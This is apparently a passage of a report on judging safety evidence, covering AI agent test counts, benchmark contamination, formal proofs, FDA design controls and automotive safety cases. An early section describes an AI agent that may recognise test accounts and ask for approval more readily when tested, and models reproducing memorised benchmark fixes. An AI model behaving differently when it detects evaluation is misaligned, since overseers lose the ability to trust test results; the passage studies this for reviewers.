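The audit covered only problems that a model had often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lenient produce passes, which teams seldom investigate. The coding agent's tests could include many that are too lenient. A test might check that an approval request appeared on the screen but not that the command waited for an answer. Another might pass because the agent crashed or refused the task and so deleted nothing. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they think a model should answer easy, harmless questions, but a test for unapproved deletions would count a refusal as a pass. The reviewer should remove every test in which the agent never tried to delete anything, since those tests don't test the gate. Breaking the gate on purpose would also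 be worthwhile, to see how many of the 2,400 tests then fail.

### Systems that have met the tests before

Besides flawed tests, OpenAI objected that the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code that AI companies use for training. Its audit tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some problems each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting that the problem description didn't spell out. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered which version of the software had introduced the setting, which was in the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

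The coding agent's maker could have the same problem with private tests. If engineers use failed deletion tests as training examples, the agent may learn to handle those 60 situations and little else. The reviewer can ask for tests that nobody has used to train the agent or to decide which version to release.

An agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. This can't affect the gate, which is ordinary software and treats every command alike. But a language model may detect that a customer is called "test-account-17" or that every folder is a few minutes old. If it then asks for approval more readily than it would in operation, the 2,400 passes show only how it behaves in tests, and running more tests like them wouldn't fix this. The team can make tests harder to recognise by replaying tasks from real customers, with their permission. It can also compare how often the agent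 asks for approval in tests and in operation. A large difference would be a reason not to apply the test results to customers, though it wouldn't prove that the agent recognises tests, because the tasks may differ too.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can avoid sampling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Even a year of fuzzing without a crash covers only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all the inputs within its stated limits, so there is no failure rate to bound.

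Those limits matter as much as the word "proved", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists several. The proofs cover 239 specified ways into the libraries, not every way of using them. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They show that a program finishes without a crash or memory error, not that its answer is right.

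Faults can also lie in the software a program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof, and nobody had verified the runtime.

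The approval gate is a good candidate for a proof because it is small and has a clear job. But someone has to specify what it must do. A proof that it holds every command named "delete" might well have succeeded for release 4.2, because the batch request had a different name. The reviewer would still have to check by hand that the specification covers every destructive operation. Nobody can yet define "behaves safely" precisely enough to prove it of the language model, so tests remain the main evidence for the model.

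### A usable test count

Whatever test logs the law requires a maker to keep, the reviewer needs six facts with any count: the version, how the team selected the tests, what counts as a pass, how many times each test ran, what failed, and what the team left out. For release 4.3 they might read:

> Version: Release 4.3, build 117, with the language model installed on 11 August 2026
>
> Selection: 60 situations written by the team, 40 variants of each; none from customers
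>
> Pass: The agent issued a destructive command, and no data changed until a person approved it
>
> Repeats: Five runs per test; all five must pass
>
> Failures: None in build 117; 12 in build 115, all involving batch requests, since repaired
>
> Exclusions: 9 tests in which the agent never tried to delete anything

This is less impressive than "2,400 run, 2,400 passed", but a reviewer can use it. The bound is between 0.125% and 5%, probably nearer the lower end, and it applies to deletions like the ones the team imagined. Because build 115 had 12 failures, the repair needs to be checked with new batch tests that the engineers hadn't seen when they made it. If a random sample of 3,000 deletions from customers' logs were replayed in test accounts without a failure, that would support a bound of one in 1,000. To support a bound of one in a million, the maker would need either millions more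 tests or an argument from the gate's design, such as evidence that the agent no longer has permission to delete anything itself.

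## Medical device software: records as proof of a controlled design

An argument based on a product's design needs records of how the team designed it, and US law has required medical device makers to keep such records since 1997. Tartal's training presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, traces the requirement to a study of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989, which found that adequate design control might have prevented 44% of them. In 1990 Congress let the FDA regulate how companies design devices as well as how they manufacture them. The resulting rules, usually called design controls, require companies to write down what a device must do, check the design against those requirements, and approve design changes before making them.

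The clinic assistant from the start of the report shows what this adds to an ordinary decision record. Suppose the FDA regulates it as a medical device because it advises patients on doses.

### One decision as a device maker would record it

The clinic team decided in ADR 14 to pass every reply that mentions a dose through a second model. A device maker would spread this decision over several linked records. The first would state the user's need, which is that patients must not receive a dose meant for someone of a different age.

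A design input turns the need into something the team can test. In Tartal's example, a device has to be "portable", and the team specifies a weight of 3 lb, give or take 1 kg, which would allow anything from 0.8 to 5.2 lb. Somebody notices the mixed units and changes the margin to 1 lb. For the clinic assistant, the input might be that the dose check holds at least 99% of replies whose dose conflicts with the patient's file.

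The team also lists the ways the assistant could hurt someone and chooses a control for each. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) ranks the options: first a design that removes or reduces the hazard, then protective measures such as automatic checks and alarms, and last warnings and training. The dose check is a protective measure. Removing the hazard would have meant blocking every mention of medicine, which the team rejected in ADR 14 because it would stop most useful replies. In a device maker's file, that reason justifies choosing a weaker kind of protection, so a reviewer should expect some evidence for it.

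The design outputs are what the team produces to meet the inputs, here the code, the second model, its settings and the installation instructions. The team reviews its results at suitable stages. Tartal's reviewers realise that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device, so it has to fit into a standard emergency bag, which becomes a new input. A review of the dose check might bring in a pharmacist who asks what happens to held replies at the weekend. The FDA's webinar slides on risk and design, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), list the minutes of these reviews among a maker's risk documents.

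Verification checks that the design outputs meet the design inputs, which Tartal summarizes as "I made the device correctly". Validation checks that the device suits its intended use, which Tartal summarizes as "I made the correct device". To verify the dose check, the team could run 2,000 replies with wrong doses through it and require it to hold at least 1,980. To validate it, the team would install the production version in a few clinics and watch what the pharmacists do with held replies. If they release the replies without reading them, the assistant has failed validation even though it passed verification.

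The file connects these records by number, so that a reviewer can trace the hazard to its test:

> HAZ-04 (hazard): A reply gives a dose for the wrong age group
>
> SRS-21 (requirement): Hold at least 99% of replies whose dose conflicts with the patient's file
>
> SDS-21 (design): A second model compares each dose with the patient's age and weight
>
> SYS-40 (system test): 2,000 replies with wrong doses, 1,991 held; passed on version 2.2.0

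A reviewer can follow the chain from either end to find a hazard that leads to no test or a piece of the design that leads back to no requirement. But a hazard that nobody thought of has no number, so the chain can look complete without it. The links also don't show whether SYS-40 is a good test.

Of the parts of this system, change control would have helped the clinics most. Version 2.3.0 let replies under 40 words skip the dose check, and the changelog described this as a way to halve the delay. ISO 13485, the international standard that the FDA now uses, requires a maker to review a design change, verify or validate it as appropriate, and approve it before implementing it. A reviewer would have had to compare the 40-word rule with SRS-21, which makes no exception for short replies. If a fifth of the replies with wrong doses are that short, the check can hold at most 80% of them. The reviewer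 could still have overlooked this, but the file would record who approved the change and why.

The old regulation required a designated person to sign and date the approval of the design inputs. In Tartal's outline of the current rules, the manufacturer's own plan assigns roles and responsibilities, and an "appropriate team" does the reviews. A reviewer should therefore check who signed, because a signature from the engineer who wrote the 40-word rule adds very little evidence.

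### What FDA inspectors may see

The current rules, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026 and give ISO 13485:2016 the force of law in the United States, with some additions. The FDA's question-and-answer page, *Quality Management System Regulation*, describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar" and gives closer alignment with other countries' regulators as a main reason for the switch. A company with an ISO 13485 certificate still has to accept FDA inspections.

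The design and development file has replaced the design history file. The old file had to show that the company developed the design according to its approved plan and the regulation. The new one covers a type or family of devices and has to contain or refer to records showing that the company met the design and development requirements, including those for changes. Both definitions concern conformity to requirements, so a complete file is mainly process evidence.

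The file may also start late. Tartal recommends beginning formal design and development as research ends, and the rules require it before a clinical trial. The FDA's main web page on the regulation, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, confirms that experimental devices in trials are not exempt. But the team building an AI product may have chosen the model and training data while it still regarded the work as research, so the file might contain those choices without the reasons for them.

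The FDA's manual for its inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), lets them demand design records only after a company has made the device or taken a step that shows it is developing one, such as applying to sell it or submitting plans for a clinical study. If the company then refuses or delays an inspection, the device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can ask a court to seize it.

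Since February, inspectors may also read three kinds of record that the old regulation shielded: internal audits, supplier audits, and management reviews, in which senior staff assess how well the quality system works. A reviewer should value these records because a company's own staff are supposed to write down problems in them. At a public meeting in April, the FDA (2026) said that inspectors are expected to cover them in baseline inspections and in inspections before a high-risk device is approved. In other inspections, whether to cover them depends on the risks. If design faults have led to a serious recall, for example, the inspector may want to see how the company audited its design process.

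Inspectors may also read records from before February 2026, but the FDA doesn't expect companies to rewrite them in the new terminology. This is sensible, since a rewritten record would be poor evidence of what the company knew at the time.

Auditors may write less frankly now that an inspector might read their reports. The FDA defends the change by saying that makers already have to show these records to other regulators, so it creates no extra burden. That argument addresses workload, but it also suggests that companies selling abroad had reason to be guarded before 2026, so the new rule may reduce candour less than it seems to.

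The manual also bars inspectors from commenting on the "adequacy, safety, or efficacy of a particular design" on the form that lists their observations. They can comment only on the company's procedures and whether it followed them. An inspector could write that the clinic team never assessed the risk of the 40-word rule, but not that the rule is dangerous. Other FDA staff judge the design itself when the company applies to sell the device. Procedural failures can still lead to regulatory action under the manual, for example if a company doesn't assess design changes before making them, or makes a change that seems to need new clearance without asking for it.

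Inspectors choose records based on the product's risks and their own experience, and the FDA told the April meeting that they don't use statistical sampling. Choosing records this way is good for finding faults, but a clean inspection can't support a claim like "fewer than 5% of the records are wrong" the way a clean random sample of 59 records could.

### What goes into an application

A moderate-risk device usually reaches the US market through a premarket notification (510(k)), in which the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. High-risk devices generally need a fuller approval. The FDA's 2023 guidance describes the software records that should accompany either kind of application. The guidance isn't binding. It still uses the old regulation's terms, so the FDA has added a note directing readers to the matching parts of ISO 13485.

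The amount of documentation depends on the possible harm. The enhanced level applies if a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the maker has to judge this as if the device had no risk controls. The clinic team therefore couldn't justify the basic level by saying that the dose check catches mistakes.

| Record | Basic level | Enhanced level adds |
|---|---|---|
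| Design | Requirements and architecture diagrams | Detailed design specification |
| Tests | Summary of all testing, plus the full plan and report for tests of the whole system | Full plans and reports for tests of single units and of how they work together |
| Development practices | Summary, or a declaration of conformity to parts of IEC 62304 | Complete configuration and maintenance plans, or a broader declaration |
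| Version history | Every tested version and all changes since the one before | Nothing |
| Known faults | Each unresolved fault, its effect on safety, and the reason for leaving it | Nothing |

For system tests, the FDA wants the expected result, the observed result and the verdict, so "412 tests run, 412 passed" would not be enough at either level. The FDA also asks which version the team tested, what it changed after failures, and whether it reran old tests to look for side effects.

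The guidance offers a way to handle failure rates too low to test. It warns that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate and that unrealistically low estimates lead to the wrong controls. Where a worst-case assumption is appropriate, the maker should set the probability to 1, which means assuming that the software will fail and working out what happens next. The clinic assistant's team could have used this method to find a serious weakness without running any tests. Pharmacists see only the replies that the dose check holds, so if the check misses a wrong dose, nothing else stops that dose from reaching the patient.

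The version history is stricter than a changelog because it should cover all changes, including those that users wouldn't notice. The last entry has to be the version that customers will get, with any differences from the tested version and an assessment of their effect:

> 2.3.0-rc2 (5 May 2026): Tested. Dose check skips replies under 40 words; replies in Spanish
>
> 2.3.0 (12 May 2026): Released. Differs from rc2 in the wording of two Spanish templates; no effect on safety

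This makes it harder for a team to validate one version and quietly ship another, although a claim of "no effect on safety" is only the maker's opinion.

An unresolved fault is one the maker knows about and has decided not to fix. The maker has to explain how it found the fault, what effect the fault could have, and why the risk of leaving it is acceptable, so a lack of time before the release is not a sufficient reason. Lists of unresolved faults are fairly credible because the maker would rather have nothing to put in them. For a large program, an empty list might worry an experienced reviewer more than a long one.

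The FDA also warns in its guidance that design files created after the work could raise doubts about whether the developer controls its design process, because the design specification should have guided the programmers. Parnas and Clements thought a tidied-up account was the best documentation a software team could leave, but a device maker who followed their advice would give the FDA reason for suspicion. Detecting a file written afterwards still depends on dates that the maker couldn't have altered.

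For devices that use machine learning, the FDA asks what data the model was trained on, how, when and where that data was collected, and what the maker did about possible biases. These questions are hard to answer when another company supplied the model. The guidance calls such components "off-the-shelf" software, meaning that the device maker can't claim complete control over their life cycle.

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, has a rule for these components. If a failure in one could contribute to a hazard, the maker must check the supplier's published list of known faults for the version it uses. This works for a database, whose supplier can describe the conditions that trigger each bug. The supplier of a language model can't list all the questions to which it will give a wrong dose, so the clinic team would have to look for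 them itself. The standard also requires a trail linking each change request to its problem report and its approval. The FDA accepts a declaration of conformity to the relevant clauses of IEC 62304 in place of some documents about development practices. A reviewer outside the FDA may want to see the trail, because the declaration is only the maker's claim that it exists.

The 2023 guidance does not cover software that device makers use to run their production or quality systems, which would include a program that keeps the official tally of test results. The old regulation required companies to validate such tools against an established protocol and document the results. The FDA slides suggest matching the validation effort to the risk of using the software. Anyone relying on the 412 passes should at least ask whether the team has ever given the program a test that was bound to fail.

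Under a law from December 2022, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application as long as it keeps to the plan. In its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks makers to describe the changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The clinic team might get permission to retrain the second model on the names of new medicines, provided that each retrained version still holds 99% of wrong doses in a fixed test. That plan would not cover the 40-word rule.

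These plans are unusually good evidence for a later reviewer. The maker gives the regulator a copy of its commitments before making the change, so it can't adjust the pass mark after seeing the results.

### What inspections and recalls show

The first results under the new regulation concern procedures. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that risk management topped the list of inspectors' observations between February and mid-April 2026. Problems with outsourcing came second and poor handling of complaints third. Risk management may rank first partly because the FDA had told inspectors to concentrate on it. The ranking also doesn't show how common each problem is. Because of the manual's restriction, none of these observations is a finding that a particular design was unsafe.

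Recalls are closer to evidence about the products themselves. Tartal cites an FDA report on the years 2003 to 2012, when design controls had been in force for at least five years. The most frequent causes of recalls were still design, software, and faulty materials or components. This shows that companies legally required to document their designs kept selling some badly designed devices. It doesn't show that design controls failed, because there might have been many more recalls without them.

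### Why infusion pumps need an argument

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate, were a prominent example. The FDA's guidance on them lists the most frequently reported problems, including software errors, confusing instructions, dead batteries, silent alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Some makers had reported the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to problems that the makers could have corrected during design. By then, design controls had applied to these companies for more than a decade.

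In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that pump makers submit a safety case, which it calls a safety assurance case, for each new or modified pump. In the final version, issued in December 2014, the FDA (2014) described this as one way to improve the pumps' safety. According to a later FDA notice, pumps became the first test of the idea because the agency's programme for improving them was already considering assurance cases as a way to improve reviews before sale.

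An ordinary design file might trace the hazard of a flat battery to an alarm and a passed test. In an assurance case, the maker also has to argue that the test is adequate evidence and that the pass mark is right. The FDA recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, which addresses the main weakness of the numbered chain. It provides tables of hazards and their causes, such as a pump hung so far above the patient that the drug flows freely, or a child or pet tampering with a pump at home. Makers are supposed to add the hazards specific to their own design.

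The FDA then checks the arguments against reports from pumps already in use, which are evidence the maker can't easily arrange. The clinic assistant's reviewers could likewise compare the claims about the dose check with patients' complaints.

In August 2010, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that the FDA was dissatisfied with the first assurance cases for infusion pumps. The agency may also have underestimated the work. According to an FDA notice (2013), it originally estimated about 56 hours per assurance case, or one hour for each of the 56 hazards in the draft. An hour is enough to fill in a row of a table, but very little time to justify a control and the evidence behind it.

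Evidence on the effect of assurance cases comes mainly from a pilot of 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, assurance cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. Manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA's review time didn't change significantly.

These results are encouraging for makers, but they cover only what happened to the applications. Clearances could have risen because the pumps were safer or because the makers explained them better. The pilot also overlapped with other efforts to improve pumps. The FDA wrote to the makers in April 2010, held a workshop that May, and from November 2011 inspected all 20 registered manufacturers. Even a fall in injuries would therefore be hard to credit to assurance cases alone. A better test would compare reports of harm from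 pumps with and without an assurance case, matched by maker, type and age, and adjusted for the number of each in use in hospitals.

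## Automotive software: records inside a required safety case

The FDA recommends an assurance case for infusion pumps, but ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics, has required a safety case since its first edition in 2011. *Automated Safety Case Compilation for Product-based Argumentation* (Armengaud, 2014) quotes that edition's definition of a safety case as an argument that an item's safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence compiled from the work products. An item is the system under examination, such as an airbag, and work products are the documents and other results that required activities must produce.

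The standard is not a law. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electronics industry's association, ZVEI, explains that a carmaker can get a vehicle approved without complying with it. Suppliers follow it because most of their contracts require it, and carmakers follow it because German product liability law makes them pay for damage if they can't prove they used state-of-the-art development methods. ZVEI concludes that companies should treat compliance as necessary, since only a judge could decide otherwise. A judge may therefore read an airbag's safety case years after the engineers wrote it.

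### From a hazard to a test

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), a guideline to the first edition, uses the airbag as an example. The team first describes what the airbag does, the system's boundaries, and any assumptions about the rest of the car. It then looks for hazards, such as the airbag going off without a crash.

The team gives each hazardous event three ratings: severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3. A 3 for controllability means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Together the ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table for this, but adding up the ratings gives the same result:

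> Sum of 10: ASIL D
>
> 9: ASIL C
>
> 8: ASIL B
>
> 7: ASIL A
>
> 6 or less: no ASIL, only ordinary quality management

An airbag that goes off on a motorway could kill someone (3), drivers spend a lot of time at such speeds (4), and many of them would lose control (3). The ratings add up to 10, so the team assigns ASIL D. If it had decided that 90% of drivers would keep control, the sum would be 9 and the later work could be less strict. A reviewer should therefore ask what an optimistic rating was based on. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires the team to validate its assumptions about how people will react.

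The team then writes a safety goal for the hazard and works down from it to the design:

> HZ-2 (hazard): Airbag deploys without a crash; ASIL D
>
> SG-2 (safety goal): The airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it
>
> FSR-5 (functional requirement): A second, redundant function confirms that the car is in a collision
>
> TSR-14 (technical requirement): Two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, each control one firing circuit; the airbag fires only if both circuits close
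>
> TC-208 (test): Crash signal sent to one accelerometer only; airbag does not fire; passed on version 3.1

The record numbers and the test are invented, but the goal and the design come from ISO's guideline. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal.

After this test, an engineer saves memory by passing the signals from both accelerometers through one shared filter. The commit message, "Reuse filter code", is accurate. TC-208 passes again on the new version because the filter works and only one accelerometer receives a crash signal. But a fault in the filter could now make both accelerometers appear to report a crash, so they are no longer independent.

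### Who checks the work

ISO 26262 has two layers of checking. The first is verification, by review or test, against the safety requirements one level up. The new version of the airbag could easily pass a verification review because it still has two accelerometers and two circuits.

The second layer consists of confirmation measures. In a confirmation review, someone checks whether a work product, such as the hazard analysis, meets the standard's requirements. In a functional safety audit, someone checks whether the team followed the required processes. In a functional safety assessment, someone judges whether the item as a whole achieves functional safety and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

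ISO's guideline illustrates the difference between verification and confirmation with an example that would matter for the airbag. The standard lets a team split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower level if the parts are sufficiently independent. Verification checks the design against the technical requirements, while confirmation checks that the team analysed failures that could affect both parts and that this analysis justifies calling them independent. A good assessor would notice that the airbag's analysis is older than the shared filter. The 2018 edition of the standard is still current, although ISO has listed its part on splitting requirements for revision since July 2024.

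The strictness of the assessment depends on the highest ASIL among the item's safety goals:

| Highest ASIL | Functional safety assessment | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | No requirement or recommendation | Not specified |
| B | Recommended, but the team may omit or simplify it | Someone other than the author of the work |
| C | Required | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager |
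| D | Required | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The review of the hazard analysis is an exception, since it needs the highest degree of independence whatever the ASIL. This makes sense because the hazard analysis sets the ASIL, and a team could otherwise assign a low rating to get a lenient reviewer.

Even at ASIL D, the assessor may work for the same company. ZVEI notes that there is no established qualification scheme for assessors, so the industry relies on their experience and reputation. ZVEI recommends involving the assessor early, which helps a team avoid discovering problems just before production, but the assessor may then judge a design they helped shape. Assessors also typically rely on the results of earlier audits and reviews. Someone outside the company should therefore ask which work products the assessor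 opened and whether the assessor has ever recommended rejection.

Suppliers build much of a modern car, but assessors can judge whether an item is safe only by assessing the complete item. According to ISO's guideline, an assessment at a supplier has a limited scope and feeds into the carmaker's own assessment. A supplier that develops only ASIL A parts of an ASIL D item may not need an assessment. The carmaker and supplier sign an agreement on which work products the supplier will hand over, so the carmaker might receive a report on the airbag's filter but not the commit history.

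The company may have to update the assessment after a change that affects functional safety. Somebody has to recognise the effect first, and a description like "Reuse filter code" doesn't show that the change could affect an airbag's safety.

### A folder of work products

Palin, Ward, Habli and Rivett pointed out in 2011 that a company could read the standard as requiring only a set of work products, which are compiled progressively into the safety case. The standard specifies these documents in much more detail than the argument that should connect them, and it contains little guidance for assessors on judging that argument. The first edition's criteria for reviewing a safety case's completeness were that the work products refer to one another traceably, don't contradict one another, and leave no open issue that could violate a safety goal. A team could meet all three without explaining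 its design decisions, such as why two accelerometers are enough.

ISO's own guideline says that "the role of the safety argument is often neglected", and that a company can present many pages of evidence without explaining how they relate to the safety objectives. The 2018 edition introduced what it calls "objective oriented" confirmation measures. ZVEI explains that an assessor should now judge whether the project achieved the standard's objectives, and treat fulfilled requirements as only an indication that it did. This makes it harder to pass with complete documentation but a weak safety argument, though it also makes the outcome depend even more on the assessor's judgement.

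The standard gives engineers' reasons a formal role. A company claiming compliance may depart from a requirement if it has a rationale and someone has evaluated that rationale under the standard's rules. It may also replace a recommended method with another if it explains why the replacement meets the same requirement. ISO's guideline accepts documentation in any form or medium, so a decision record in the team's repository could contain such a rationale. An assessor would then have to judge the reasons as well as check that the file exists, a level of scrutiny that most decision records don't receive.

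Armengaud, an engineer at the Austrian company AVL, built a tool that does part of the compiling. It extracts the hazards, safety goals, requirements, component failures and tests from a project's existing files and links them in one summary. It can find a requirement without a test, an empty field, or a safety goal with a lower ASIL than its worst hazard, which people tend to miss in a file with thousands of entries. But the tool copies only the number and title of each test, and Armengaud leaves human reviewers to decide whether the test suits the requirement. For the airbag, the tool would report an unbroken chain from HZ-2 to TC-208 both before and after the engineer added the shared filter.

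One way to address the weakness is to give teams a template for the argument. Many templates use Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety case as a diagram linking each claim to the reasoning and evidence below it. A template for SG-2 might require the team to argue separately that its requirements are sufficient to prevent an accidental deployment, that the finished airbag meets them, and that the design has added no new hazards. Evidence for the second claim will usually fill most of the folder. For the first claim, the team has to explain why two accelerometers are enough and what could make both of them wrong.

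MISRA, a UK-based group best known for its programming rules for cars, published guidelines for such arguments in 2019, but they covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) extends the work to vehicles with high or full automation, and includes their manufacture, operation, maintenance and scrapping as well as their development. Templates make a missing argument easy to spot, but a team can still fill them in thoughtlessly.

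UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, goes further by centring on the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case must address, along with hazards and mistakes that developers often overlook, but doesn't prescribe a development process or tests with pass marks. The developer has to address each required topic or explain why it doesn't apply, which provides some protection against hazards that nobody on the team thought of. An independent assessor then examines whether the safety case's argument holds.

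UL 4600 also requires measurements, called safety performance indicators, that show whether the claims remain true once the vehicle is on the road. If the airbag's safety case claims that the two accelerometers almost never signal a false crash together, the maker could count how often they do. A rise would be evidence against that claim, even if no airbag had gone off. But the standard lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so an assessor can find that a safety case supports its conclusion without agreeing that the risk is low enough.

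### AI inside the vehicle

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. This suits an airbag better than a camera that recognises pedestrians for automatic braking. The camera, its processor and its software may all work as designed and still fail to recognise a person carrying a large cardboard box.

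Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind and misuse that the maker could have foreseen, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research. The survey also relates them to rare situations that were missing from a model's training. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

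In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a safety requirement to the code that implements it, but a neural network has no line of code for recognising a person with a box. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore extends the chain of records to the training and test data, the choice of model, the model's measured performance, and the safeguards that limit the effect of a mistake. The developer must also produce an assurance argument for the AI system and monitor its performance in use.

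Some of AI engineers' everyday decisions therefore belong in the safety case. A record of why the team excluded blurred pictures from the training data would be minor in most projects, but for the pedestrian camera it could explain why the model performs badly in heavy rain. The specification leaves the developer to set and defend numerical targets, such as how many pedestrians the camera may miss, so compliance doesn't mean that a model has reached any particular level of performance.

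### Using Linux in a car

Carmakers also want to use software whose authors never followed ISO 26262. The standard has long offered them a "proven in use" argument, based on a product's record in service. For ASIL D, the product must have run for 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. This comes from the same calculation as the 3/*n* rule for test counts, but with 70% confidence instead of 95%:

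> −ln(1 − 0.70) ≈ 1.2
>
> 1.2 / (one failure per billion hours) = 1.2 billion hours

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would need three years to reach this total. The company must also analyse every change made during that time, because hours driven with an older version count only if the change does not affect the argument. That is manageable for a simple controller that stays the same for a decade, but harder for Linux, a free operating system that has tens of millions of lines of code and changes every day.

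ISO/PAS 8926, also from 2024, provides a framework for using existing software of this kind. The evaluation depends on how much the company knows about the software's origin and development, and on how complex the software is. Broadly, the more doubt these factors leave, the more of its own evidence the company has to supply.

Linux has an unusually complete public record of its development. Each change has a commit message, and many messages contain standard lines that a program can search for. A "Fixes" line identifies the earlier commit that introduced a fault, so a reviewer can measure how long faults survive before someone repairs them. A "Reviewed-by" line means that the named person reviewed the change and found it acceptable. People add the more common "Signed-off-by" line mainly to certify that they have the right to pass on the code, though a reviewer new to Linux might mistake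 it for approval. Even thousands of these lines are weak evidence that anyone checked the code for use in a car, although they are good evidence of where it came from.

In 2025 the certification company exida certified Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Linux for cars, to ASIL B. In doing so, it accepted that a company can build an adequate safety case for Linux even though the original programmers hadn't worked to ISO 26262. ASIL B is well below the level the airbag needs. Red Hat doesn't know every car that will run the system, so it has to assume certain conditions of use. ZVEI explains that the supplier of such a component lists its constraints, and the work left for the customer, in a safety manual. A carmaker can rely on the certificate only if it follows the manual.

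Codethink, a British software company, organises these records in its Trustable Software Framework. Engineers write short statements about the software, link each one to the statements that support it, and attach evidence to the lowest-level statements. The statements cover matters such as the code's origin, how the team built it and its test results. People or automated checks then score the evidence, and a program combines the scores. All of this is stored in the same repository as the code. If someone edits a statement, the tool marks its links as suspect until a person has reviewed them.

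In 2025 exida completed a baseline safety assessment of CTRL OS, a Linux-based system that Codethink developed with this framework. The assessment supports the approach as a starting point, but a car that uses CTRL OS still needs its own safety case. Graydon and Holloway's examples suggest caution about any calculated confidence in a safety argument, including the combined scores here. The suspect links may be more useful to a reviewer, because they show which parts of an argument nobody has reconsidered since a change. If a statement about the airbag's accelerometers had cited the filter code as evidence, and the tool had been tracking that file, it could have flagged the commit "Reuse filter code" even if nobody had noticed that the change was important.

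### Software updates after sale

Regulators have separate rules for changing cars that people already own. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, applies in countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including those of the European Union. It requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing software updates. For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects anything the authority approved, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. The carmaker must also know which vehicles are compatible with the update and which software they are running.

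An approval authority can ask for these records. They are much more useful to it than a changelog entry such as "Various improvements", because the carmaker has to state whether the update affects the approval. Software relevant to an approval can also have its own identification number, which changes when the carmaker alters the software in a way that matters to the approval. This makes an unannounced change easier to detect, if the carmaker classified it correctly. An engineer who thinks a new filter only saves memory may mistakenly report that it does not affect the approval.

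### The UN rules on automated driving

New UN rules will bring safety cases for automated driving before a regulator. Newspapers reported their adoption in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the date they take effect. The binding version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails; otherwise it enters into force at the end of January 2027.

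A parallel global technical regulation covers countries outside that agreement, including the United States and China. It is a template, and each country decides whether to adopt it. The American road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that a country that can't incorporate the regulation should notify the UN in writing and give its reasons.

Both versions apply to systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather, even if a person must be ready to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The law requires the maker to do this with a safety case, which an approval authority or another designated assessor outside the company reviews before the car goes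 on sale.

The rules also require checks beyond the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists an audit of the maker's safety management, evidence that its simulations and other tests are credible, a data recorder in each vehicle, and reports of serious events after sale. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* adds that authorities should use audits, simulations and test-track trials as well as documents. The data recorder is particularly useful for corroboration. Draft guidance reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs would make its data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so investigators wouldn't depend on the maker's own tools.

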